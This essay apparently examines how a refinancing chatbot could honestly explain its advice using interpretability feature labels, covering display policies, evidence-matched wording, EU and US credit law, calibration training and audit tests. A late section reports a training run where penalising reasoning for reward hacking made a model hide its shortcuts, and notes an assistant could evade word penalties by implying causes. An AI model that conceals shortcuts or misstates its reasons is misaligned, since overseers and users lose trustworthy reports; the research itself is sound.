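The main objection to withholding labels is that it hides bias. When Chen and colleagues set a user's socioeconomic status to low, TalkTuner's chatbot wrongly said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. A user who could see the label "low socioeconomic status" would have had a reason to check. Defenders of withholding can reply that a user sees only one conversation and has nothing to compare it with, while an auditor can repeat the question thousands of times with the label changed. Auditors are therefore better placed to notice that a label has harmful effects, but users are better placed to notice that it is wrong, because an auditor usually doesn't know facts such as the user's age.

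### Showing labels as observations

If software labels a user as elderly, the user has an interest in seeing the label and correcting it, since they may be 40 and asking on behalf of their mother. Under this policy, the company would show a statement such as "a detector for older users was active" and would not call it a reason for the output.

Privacy is a serious objection. A label can put into words something the user never said, and "possible depression" on a shared screen could do real harm. The model's activations normally disappear after the conversation, but a label saved in a log can last for years. Supporters of openness can answer that hiding a guess from the user doesn't undo it, and that the company could produce labels only when the user asks, show them to nobody else and delete them afterwards. This answer works for detectors the company already runs, but it doesn't justify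 building a depression detector just to display its labels.

Users may also treat an observation as a reason, especially if it appears next to the advice. The company could put observations on a separate page and state there that nobody has tested their influence on the advice. That should help, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether readers distinguish observations from reasons. An observation offered in reply to "why?" will almost certainly sound like a reason, whatever verb it contains.

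### Useful signs that are not causes

Some researchers think interpretability tools can be worth using even if they do not identify causes. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that researchers should judge their methods by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Sailors are right to use barometers to predict storms, even though barometers do not cause them. Similarly, showing people feature labels could be worthwhile if it helps them make better decisions. In a trial by Karny and colleagues, trait scores helped people anticipate a chatbot's behaviour, which is evidence for this.

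Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if it rules out other explanations that fit the first task equally well. They cite probes, built on sparse autoencoders, that became unreliable when the data changed. A pragmatist could respond that this is a reason to keep testing on new data, which does not require a theory of causes.

A correlational label can help users predict an AI system's outputs, but a user who dislikes the advice will read a "because" sentence to find out what would change it. If the label "elderly user" is only correlated with cautious advice, a user who hides their age will get the same advice as before. Labels like this should therefore be used in warnings, such as "replies in conversations like this one are often too cautious", and not given as reasons.

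### Showing only labels that passed an intervention

This is the only one of the four policies that could justify using the word "because". It also keeps the list short. Critics can point out that tests take a lot of resources and that most answers would have no label.

The assistant can still give arguments for its advice in those cases. For example, it can point out that if refinancing costs $6,000 and saves $50 a month, the user will take ten years to recover the cost. The user can check this argument without knowing anything about the model's activations. The argument supports the advice whether or not the model used it to produce that advice, so the assistant should present it as an argument and not as an account of its own processing.

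A label that passes a test can still be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labeled features affected an answer and the test detects 80 of them. If the test compares each feature with 19 random ones, about 45 of the other 900, or 1 in 20, will pass by chance. Only 80 of the 125 displayed labels, or 64 percent, would then name real causes. Comparing each feature with 99 random ones would reduce the false passes to about 9. If the stricter test still detected the same 80 causes, about 90 percent of the displayed labels would name real causes, but the software would need about five times as many runs.

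A short list of labels can also falsely reassure people. If the assistant names only "financial risk", the user may conclude that their age had no effect. But the software may never have tested "elderly user", or it may have missed an effect because other features compensated. To avoid this, the assistant can say which other labels the software tested without finding an effect, and that it did not test the rest.

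### Showing everything with a warning

A full list of labels takes little work to produce and keeps the company from hiding embarrassing ones. It suits research demos such as Neuronpedia's, whose visitors come to look for patterns. For ordinary users, the list needs a warning such as "these labels may not reflect the reasons for this answer."

The trouble is that the same warning appears whether the stated reason is true or false. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees a warning should update their belief in a stated reason as follows:

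odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | reason true) / P(warning | reason false).

If every answer includes the warning, it appears with probability 1 whether the label is right or wrong, so seeing it doesn't change the odds that the label is right. A new user may learn from the warning that labels in general are unreliable, but after that it doesn't help them decide which ones to believe.

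Suppose 30 of 100 labels name a real cause of the output they explain. If all of them carry the same standard warning, a well-informed reader should give each one a 30 percent chance of being right. Now suppose the assistant says which labels have passed an intervention test. If 25 have passed and 20 of those name real causes, the reader can give each of the 25 an 80 percent chance. The other 75 include the remaining 10 real causes, so each has about a 13 percent chance. The labels are no more accurate overall, but the reader can now tell which ones are more likely to be right.

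A company can combine the policies by giving auditors the full list, showing users observations on request, and having the assistant use only tested labels when someone asks why. This seems the best arrangement for the refinancing assistant because each group gets the labels it can use.

### What developers' rules require

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and must not deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude could break this rule by answering "why?" with "The 'elderly user' feature was active" while knowing that nobody had tested the feature. A model that doesn't know where its labels come from could mislead the user without breaking the rule, so the software should tell the model what evidence supports each label.

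The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec offer a rule of thumb that the assistant should mention uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. A mortgage decision clearly qualifies. Both companies also discourage needless caveats, which is another reason not to put the same warning on everything. Neither document covers how a model should describe labels for its own activations.

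### What European law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that bases a decision on a high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring, to give the person affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

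For a refused loan, this right should begin to have effect in December 2027. Article 86 falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect. The European Commission explained this in a presentation, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), when the delay was still a proposal.

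A list of active features would probably not satisfy Article 86, because it does not show what role the system played in the decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A false reason would lead the person to challenge the wrong thing.

### What American law requires

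Regulation B, quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, requires US lenders that refuse someone credit to state specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's credit score was too low.

The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and four is a useful limit for displaying labels too.

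Lenders often choose reasons from a standard form, much as software chooses labels from a dictionary. An appendix to Regulation B, reproduced on CustomsMobile, warns them not to tick the closest reason if it was not the one they used. A lender that looks only at references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be too broad. By the same standard, a broad feature label would be a poor reason even if the feature affected the decision. An untested label would be worse, because it does not show that the lender's system considered the property it names at all.

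In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular about credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Under the circular, as Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises it, lenders that used AI still had to meet the notice requirements. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

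The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that harmed a protected group. This makes it more important to know whether a lender's system used age itself or only a correlated feature. The explanation "because I saw you as elderly" would wrongly suggest that the system used age if it had used only something correlated with it.

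Some states go further. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The state has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). It is unclear whether a guess inside a model, such as "elderly user", would count as data. If it did, a bank would need evidence that the AI had used the guess, not just that a detector could find it.

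These credit laws concern decisions by lenders and other organisations. When a general chatbot advises someone to wait before refinancing, the user makes the decision, so neither Article 86 nor Regulation B would normally apply. Both could matter if a bank used the chatbot's output to refuse the loan.

### How often researchers overstate their evidence

Specialists also struggle to match their words to their evidence. Joshi and colleagues sorted the language of interpretability papers into three levels and compared each claim with the method behind it:

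- **Association:** "correlates with", "predicts", "activates on".
- **Effect of an intervention:** "influences", "mediates", "is sufficient for".
- **Counterfactual or unique mechanism:** "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit".

Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5 percent) used language above the level of their evidence. In 23 cases the language was two levels too high, the largest possible gap, typically because a paper used a probe and then wrote that the model "encodes" something. Those 23 made up nearly two thirds of the 36 claims in the sample that rested on purely observational methods, which provide the same kind of evidence as feature labels. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the problem.

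The exact figures depend heavily on how one reads a few common words. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate of overstatement fell to 47 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications with human oversight, but when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found overstatement in only 41.9 percent of claims. Seven language models all gave the same rating for the strength of a claim's language in about a third of cases. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, since its coding rules put "encodes" at the highest level while its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association.

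If experts and language models disagree about what "encodes" means, a user is unlikely to interpret "the model represents you as elderly" correctly. Joshi and colleagues also classified hedged claims such as "may encode" at the same level as the unhedged claim. By that rule, "Your age may have led to this advice" is still a causal claim, though a less confident one.

Labels could follow the wording of the two papers named as good examples, whose verbs describe what a method did rather than what the model does internally. "A detector for older users was active" describes the method's result, while "I saw you as elderly" makes a claim about the model's internals that would overstate the evidence even without the word "because".

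### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table applies these levels to the refinancing assistant. All the figures in it are invented.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Refinancing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "A detector for X was active" | "I advised you to wait. A detector labelled 'elderly user' was active during our conversation. Nobody has checked how accurate it is or whether it affected my advice." |
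| Label with validated accuracy | "A detector for X was active, and it is right this often in similar conversations" | "I advised you to wait. A detector for older users was active. About half of the users it flags in conversations like this are over 64. Nobody has tested whether it affected my advice." |
| Average effect of an intervention | "In similar conversations, removing X made this answer less common" | "I advised you to wait. In tests on 1,000 refinancing conversations, removing the 'elderly user' feature lowered the share of replies that advised against the loan from 62 to 55 percent. Nobody has tested whether it made a difference in your case." |
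| Effect for this answer | "Removing X changed the answer" | "I advised you to wait partly because a feature labelled 'financial risk' was active. When the software removed it and I answered your message again, I recommended refinancing. Removing 'elderly user' did not change my advice, though your age may have mattered in some other way." |

The accuracy statement gives the share of flagged users who are over 64 because "90 percent accurate" would mislead many readers. Suppose the detector flags 90 percent of people over 64 and 10 percent of everyone else. If 100 of 1,000 users are over 64, it flags 90 older users and 90 younger ones, so only half of the flagged users are over 64. If 500 of the 1,000 were over 64, it would flag 450 older users and 50 younger ones, and the share would be 90 percent. The company therefore has to measure accuracy among people like the user.

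The wording of a label also has to reflect what the detector learned to tell apart. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label depends on the examples used for comparison. If honest texts in a dataset are also formal, "honesty" and "formality" fit the feature equally well. An "elderly user" detector that responds to talk of pensions has the same problem.

An average effect usually doesn't show whether the feature changed the advice for a particular user. The drop from 62 to 55 percent could mean that the feature decided the advice for 7 users in every 100 and made no difference to the other 93. The feature could also have raised the percentage among some users and lowered it among others, leaving a net drop of 7 points. The explanation therefore includes a statement that nobody has tested the user's own case.

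The strongest wording, "removing X changed the answer", is justified only if the software reused the same random numbers for the new reply. If it collected many replies instead, the assistant should report how the proportions changed, for example that 80 of 100 replies advised waiting with the feature and 52 of 100 without it. The assistant should also keep the phrase "a feature labelled", because a feature can affect the answer even if its label is wrong.

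### Why "linked to" is not enough

Medical journals have long had rules about this kind of wording. JAMA, a leading American journal, has told authors to use causal language, including the word "effect", only for randomised trials and to describe the results of other studies as associations. The rule is easy to enforce and prevents the most blatant overstatements.

Critics of associational wording think it replaces clear claims with vague ones. In 2018 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued that many observational studies are meant to answer a causal question, and that calling the answer an "association" only makes it harder to judge whether the study answered it well. An audit of 1,170 articles from 18 prominent health journals, published by Noah Haber and colleagues in 2022, supports part of this criticism. "Associate" was the most common word for connecting a possible cause with an outcome,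 yet more than half of the reviewers thought "association" implied some degree of causation. The articles' recommendations also often implied a stronger causal claim than the sentences reporting their findings.

An assistant could easily repeat this mistake. Many users would take the careful-sounding "Your age was linked to this advice" to mean that age was a reason for the advice, and they would not learn whether anyone has tested that. The wordings in the table therefore avoid "linked to" and "associated with". They state what the software observed and then what nobody has tested. They are longer, but a user who reads "nobody has tested whether it affected my advice" is unlikely to mistake it for a causal claim.

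### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A causal claim also depends on assumptions about the test. In 2024 Issa Dahabreh and Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo argued in JAMA that observational studies could address causal questions openly if researchers made their assumptions clear. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a similar rule for interpretability research. Under this rule, researchers should state whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

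Their evidence that researchers neglect this is suggestive but limited. They chose ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. None had a section on such assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Eight at least partly treated a good score as support for a causal claim, for example a score for how well a description matched the model's behaviour. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell what sections a paper contained. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

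The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which researchers edited the direction they believed represented a feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Editing a different direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change. The first result therefore did not show that the named feature was responsible, though anyone who saw only that result would have wrongly concluded that it did.

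A refinancing user does not need a methods section, but the assistant could put a short note behind a link:

"This is a causal claim. The software removed the 'financial risk' feature and had me answer again. Edits of the same size to 19 random features did not change my advice. The claim assumes that the edit removed little else. If it also removed other information, the real reason may be broader than the label."

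The note should also name the dictionary that supplied the label, because a different dictionary might have had no "financial risk" feature for the software to test. Lin and Liu cite a comparison of two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, in which about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one.

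## Training a model to hedge in proportion to the evidence

Fixed templates could ensure that the wording of every explanation matches the evidence, but the assistant has to answer follow-up questions, such as "would you have told my daughter the same?", in its own words. The models in Okumura's experiment could recognise the limits of correlational evidence but mostly ignored them when a prompt asked for practical advice. Training might make models take those limits into account by habit, and might also teach the assistant to estimate which labels matter, so that it can tell the user something about a label that nobody has tested.

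One possible recipe has three steps.

1. Build an answer key. Software ablates labelled features in many conversations and records whether each removal changed the reply more than removing random features did. Researchers have built similar keys for short factual sentences and multiple-choice questions, but not for advice in a chat.
2. Fine-tune the model on explanations worded to match the key. Researchers have trained models to state the results of interventions, but only as flat predictions.
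3. Reward the model for stating how likely it is that a label affected the reply, using a rule that favours honest probabilities. Researchers have done this for confidence in answers, but not for confidence in explanations.

No published experiment appears to have combined the three.

### What goes into the answer key

For the refinancing conversation, the key might contain a 1 for "financial risk", because ablating that feature changed the advice, and a 0 for "elderly user" and "formal tone". During training, the assistant sees the conversation and the labels and learns to predict the ablation results, which it is not shown. If the context already reports a test of a label, the assistant should instead learn to state that result in wording that fits the type of evidence.

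Testing three labels takes 61 runs per conversation, so a key with 10,000 conversations takes 610,000 runs. The company does this once before release, whereas in live chats it would have to test the labels every time.

The ablation test passes some unimportant features and misses some real causes, so the key contains the same errors. Suppose the test detects 80 percent of real causes and wrongly passes 5 percent of other features. If 55 of 100 labels are real causes, the key will record about 46 as causes. If only 5 are, it will record about 9, and more than half of those will be false. A model that learned this key perfectly would give a confidence of 46 percent when the correct figure is 55, and 9 percent when it is 5.

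Another difficulty is that if removing a feature hardly ever changes the reply, the model can do well by always predicting "no effect". *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with models that refuse almost every harmful request, since the right prediction is then nearly always that the model would still refuse. A balanced key, with equal numbers of causes and non-causes, removes the shortcut, but the model would learn that half of all labels are causes when the real figure might be 30 percent. The company could use a balanced key for step 2 and naturally occurring conversations for step 3, though nobody appears to have tested this.

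### Training models on the results of interpretability experiments

The closest test of step 2 is *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025). Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and colleagues fine-tuned "explainer" models to answer three kinds of question about a target model, using the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers.

One question was what kind of text activates a given feature. The researchers took sparse-autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B, inserted each feature's direction into the explainer's prompt in place of a token, and trained the explainer to write the feature's Neuronpedia label, which is still correlational. They then tested it on 1,550 new features, and a language model scored how closely its labels matched Neuronpedia's, from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features. Copying the label of the most similar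 training feature scored 58.5, and the untrained model scored 40.1 with the best of five attempts.

The other two questions were about causes. For activation patching, the researchers gave the target a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of". They replaced its activations at one token, across about a quarter of its layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether it still answered "France". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be. For input ablation, the target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed.

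The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as the target. The F1 score, here out of 100, measures how well the explainer predicted whether the answer would change, and penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

| Explainer | Patching, fully correct (percent) | Patching, F1 | Hint removal, fully correct (percent) | Hint removal, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
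| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 44.4 |

Training made the largest difference. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change on only 8.6 percent of the hint questions, but it changed on about half of them. After training, Qwen3-8B explained itself better than Llama-3.1-8B explained it, by 10 percentage points for patching and 25 for hints.

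For feature labels, however, models closely related to the target did as well as the target itself. Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the features of Llama-3.1-8B, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better when their activations resembled the target's. The advantage may therefore come from reading the inserted direction, which requires no knowledge of how the model reached an answer. An assistant that sees only the words "elderly user" in its context has no inserted direction to read.

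### Errors in Li and colleagues' answer key

The Neuronpedia labels were often wrong. When the team examined 100 outputs that the judge had scored 0, they blamed 43.5 percent on poor Neuronpedia labels, only about 28 percent on ordinary mistakes by the explainer, 18 percent on features that are almost never active, and 11 percent on errors by the judge. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label described technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly wrote that the feature responds to comparisons and contrasts.

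This check covered only apparent failures. When Neuronpedia's label is wrong and the explainer reproduces it, the judge gives full marks, so some of the successes are probably copied errors. An answer key built from ablation results would avoid copied errors about whether a feature mattered, because ablation measures this. But the feature's name could still be wrong, and an assistant trained on the key would repeat the wrong name.

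The explainers also give a single outcome with no indication of confidence. If a removal has a 55 percent chance of changing the answer, an explainer that always gives the more likely outcome will output "would change" every time. Users would see the same output if the chance were 99 percent.

### What the Brier score rewards

In step 3, the assistant states a probability q that a feature affected the reply. The key supplies z, which is 1 if the feature did and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the cost

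(q − z)²,

so lower is better. If a share p of the labels are real causes, the average cost of stating q for all of them is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the assistant does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Suppose 30 percent of labels name real causes, but the share is 55 percent in one half of the labels and 5 percent in the other.

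| What the assistant states | Calculation | Average cost | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every label | 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² | 0.57 | No |
| 0.3 for every label | 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² | 0.21 | Yes |
| 0.55 for one half, 0.05 for the other | ½(0.55 × 0.45) + ½(0.05 × 0.95) | 0.1475 | Yes |

An assistant that says 0.3 for every label is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of every 100 labels are causes. But this blanket hedge helps the user no more than the same warning on every answer. A company that measured only calibration would rate this assistant as highly as one that tells the two halves apart. The Brier score is better for the second assistant, but only slightly. Saying 0.3 instead of 0.9 for every label improves the score by 0.36, while telling the halves apart improves it by only another 0.0625. Training could therefore stall at the blanket hedge. An assistant with no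 information to separate the labels cannot do better.

Telling the halves apart doesn't require access to the model's processing, either. One half might be labels about the topic, such as "financial risk", and the other half labels about the user, such as "elderly user". Anyone with the key could learn the two rates. The assistant would then give "elderly user" a 5 percent chance in every conversation, including the 5 in 100 in which that feature did affect the advice and the user has the most reason to complain.

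### Reinforcement learning for calibrated confidence

Researchers have used the Brier score to train confidence in answers. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state its confidence q and gave it the reward

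R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q = p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right along with an honest probability.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic score, a model with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

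The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often warranted. They also tested the model on six other datasets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

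| Test | Reward | Accuracy (percent) | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind of question | With Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | With Brier score | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. But a model with the same accuracy would have had a Brier score of about 0.235 if it had stated 62 percent confidence every time. A model could therefore get more than four fifths of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 by hedging everything equally. The trained model's AUC of 0.69 shows that its confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but only moderately well. On the other datasets,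 its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so an assistant trained on labels from mortgage conversations might be poorly calibrated about medical ones.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as in steps 2 and 3, can make a model less accurate. In their mathematics experiments, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1. This version was the best calibrated, but its accuracy in other subjects fell significantly, possibly because it lost some of what it had learned earlier. The more recent *RL-ARC* (2026) bases part of the training signal on the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

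The same reward could apply to explanations, with c equal to 1 if the label the assistant names as a reason is a real cause. The Brier score alone would not be enough if the assistant chose which labels to mention, because it could avoid any penalty by mentioning only "formal tone" and giving it a probability of 0. With c in the reward, the assistant does best by naming the most likely cause. However, the expected reward, p², is never negative, so the assistant would gain by naming even a label with a 5 percent chance of being a cause. If 0.25 were deducted for each named label, the assistant would gain only by naming labels with p above 0.5. This version of the reward is also untested.

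### From probabilities to words

Most explanations in a chat express uncertainty with words such as "probably" rather than numbers. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), researchers first used fine-tuning to teach models to express uncertainty, then prompting, and later several kinds of training signal, including a reward from a simulated reader. Without such methods, a model's stated confidence is not very informative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study of chain-of-thought explanations in which models stated 94 percent confidence on average, regardless of the explanation's quality.

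One line of research tries to match a model's hedges to its internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, give the usual measure for a reply of L sentences:

F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is how certain a sentence sounds to a person, and confidence is how certain the model is of it. Both run from 0 to 1. The plain average, F, can again be high when a model makes every sentence sound equally certain. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in 90 sentences and 0.1 in 10, and it writes all of them with a decisiveness of 0.9. F is then 0.92, although the model never hedges. A stricter version, cMFG, averages the score separately for each level of confidence, and would be 0.6 here if the two levels counted equally.

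According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, two recent methods improve this match. MetaFaith uses prompts, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a third method, which adjusts the hedges after the model has answered. This method outperformed prompt-based methods, but it can be only as good as the confidence estimate it starts from. In the paper's tests, the most robust estimate came from asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agreed.

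That estimate would fail for feature labels. With "elderly user" in its context, the assistant might give the user's age as the reason ten times out of ten, so the method would add no hedge. F would also be close to 1, because the assistant's wording would match its confidence. An ablation could still show that the feature had no effect. The confidence estimate for a label therefore has to come from intervention results, or from a model trained to predict them.

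### Answer keys that become outdated

Li points out in *Introspective Interpretability* that training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, so explanations that were true at the start may become false. The developer must then regenerate the key during training or hope that the behaviour doesn't change much. The 2025 study avoided the problem by keeping the target fixed, so the trained Qwen3-8B explained the original Qwen3-8B rather than itself.

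Guo, Ruis and colleagues, who include several members of the earlier team, tested what happens when the model does change. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would differ without a cue, such as a hint, using a key from the original model. They minimised

explanation error + λ × drift,

where drift measures how far the model's ordinary answers have moved from the original ones and λ sets the size of the penalty.

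The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, so parts of the key became false. The researchers report that when the model's explanation in those cases matched either its new behaviour or the old key, it matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints, 82 percent for moral judgements and 63 percent for refusals. Without the drift penalty, explanations matched the old key better. The researchers also edited activations in the hint task, and edits that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same way (r = 0.89, against 0.53 without the penalty). This suggests that the explanation had come to rely on some of the same processing as the answer.

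This can work with an imperfect key. When the researchers kept the key at a chosen level of agreement with the model's current behaviour, explanations tracked that behaviour at 70 percent agreement or more and collapsed at 60 percent or less. But a key from Llama-3.1-8B that agreed with Qwen3-8B's key in only 53 percent of cases still worked, although accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent. The wrong entries in the first experiment were random, which may have made them more harmful, but the researchers say their account of when the effect occurs is incomplete.

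These models each learned a single task, with a cue in the text that researchers could delete. Nobody has shown the same effect for ablated features, and Dingeto found that training can also move the features. It may be safer to leave the answering model unchanged and build the explainer as an add-on, like Oldfield and colleagues' monitors. The explainer then could not affect the advice, and the key would remain valid until the company next updated the model.

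### Hedges learned as a style

A model can learn how a careful explanation sounds without learning when to be careful. Much of what Pepper and colleagues' adapter learned was how to word a label. A model fine-tuned on hedged explanations could improve in a similar way, by learning that they usually contain "nobody has tested". It might then say this about a label that someone has tested.

A model's hedges may also depend on the topic or the user's tone instead of the evidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A user afraid of losing their house might therefore get a less careful explanation than a curious one. To prevent this, the training data could include pairs of conversations that are identical except for the test result in the context, so that topic and tone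 would not help the model choose its wording. Tests with placebo labels can then show whether the model learned to base its hedges on the test result.

Training for accuracy can also make explanations vaguer, as Bazzani and Mossing found with their verbalizer. The refinancing assistant could learn to say "something about your circumstances affected my advice", which is almost always true. A key with only 0s and 1s adds to the problem because it treats a feature that changed the chance of the advice by 2 percentage points the same as one that changed it by 28. The key should therefore also record the size of each effect, and the training explanations should state it.

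### Penalties that hide conduct

The assistant could get around a penalty on particular words. If it lost points for writing "because" about a label with a 0 in the key, it could write "You are 74, and borrowing is riskier at your age", which implies the same cause. A penalty for mentioning age at all would be worse, since the assistant could learn to leave age out of its explanations while age still affected its advice.

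Google observed a similar effect in a small training run separate from any production model. The run penalized the model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that satisfy the grader without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* report of October 2026. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

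In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the earlier run.

The recipe would put less pressure on the assistant to hide things, because it penalises false reports and not the conduct they describe. It should still score only the explanation that the user sees and leave the assistant's reasoning out of the reward. The assistant should also have to state a probability for every label on the list, so that it can't avoid the penalty for being wrong about "elderly user" by omitting that label.

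## Checking the explanations a model gives

A company can train its assistant to hedge without knowing whether the hedges match the evidence. An outside team could use four tests to check whether they do. The team would need several hundred past refinancing conversations, control over the feature labels shown in the context, and a way to ablate features. In every test, they would keep the assistant's advice fixed and ask why it gave that advice, so that only the explanation could change. They would also require it to state the probability that each labeled feature affected the advice. No published audit appears to combine the four tests, but each test draws on existing studies.

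### Test one: placebo labels

The auditors prepare two versions of each conversation, one with the true labels and one with placebo labels from a different conversation. Lukassen and colleagues assigned their mismatched explanations with a derangement, a random shuffle that leaves nothing in its original place. The placebos should come from other refinancing conversations, because the assistant could otherwise reject a label such as "cake recipe" from the text alone. The auditors also check that the placebo's feature was inactive. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so the correct probability that it affected the advice is zero.

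The scores are the share of explanations that present a listed label as a cause and the average probability the assistant states. The assistant fails if it uses placebos as reasons about as often and as confidently as true labels, because its reasons then don't depend on whether the labels are true. An assistant that never presents an untested label as a cause passes, even though its rate is zero in both versions. A lower rate for placebos does not prove self-knowledge, since true labels tend to fit the text better.

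A variant of the test checks for trained hedging. The auditors keep the labels but swap the notes about evidence, such as "removing this feature changed the answer" and "nobody has tested this feature". The assistant's wording should change with the notes.

Suppose the assistant uses causal wording in 50 percent of explanations with true labels and 40 percent with placebos. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

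n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01,

or about 385 explanations. Using the same conversations in both versions can reduce this number. If the wording differs between the versions in only 20 percent of conversations, about 155 conversations are enough.

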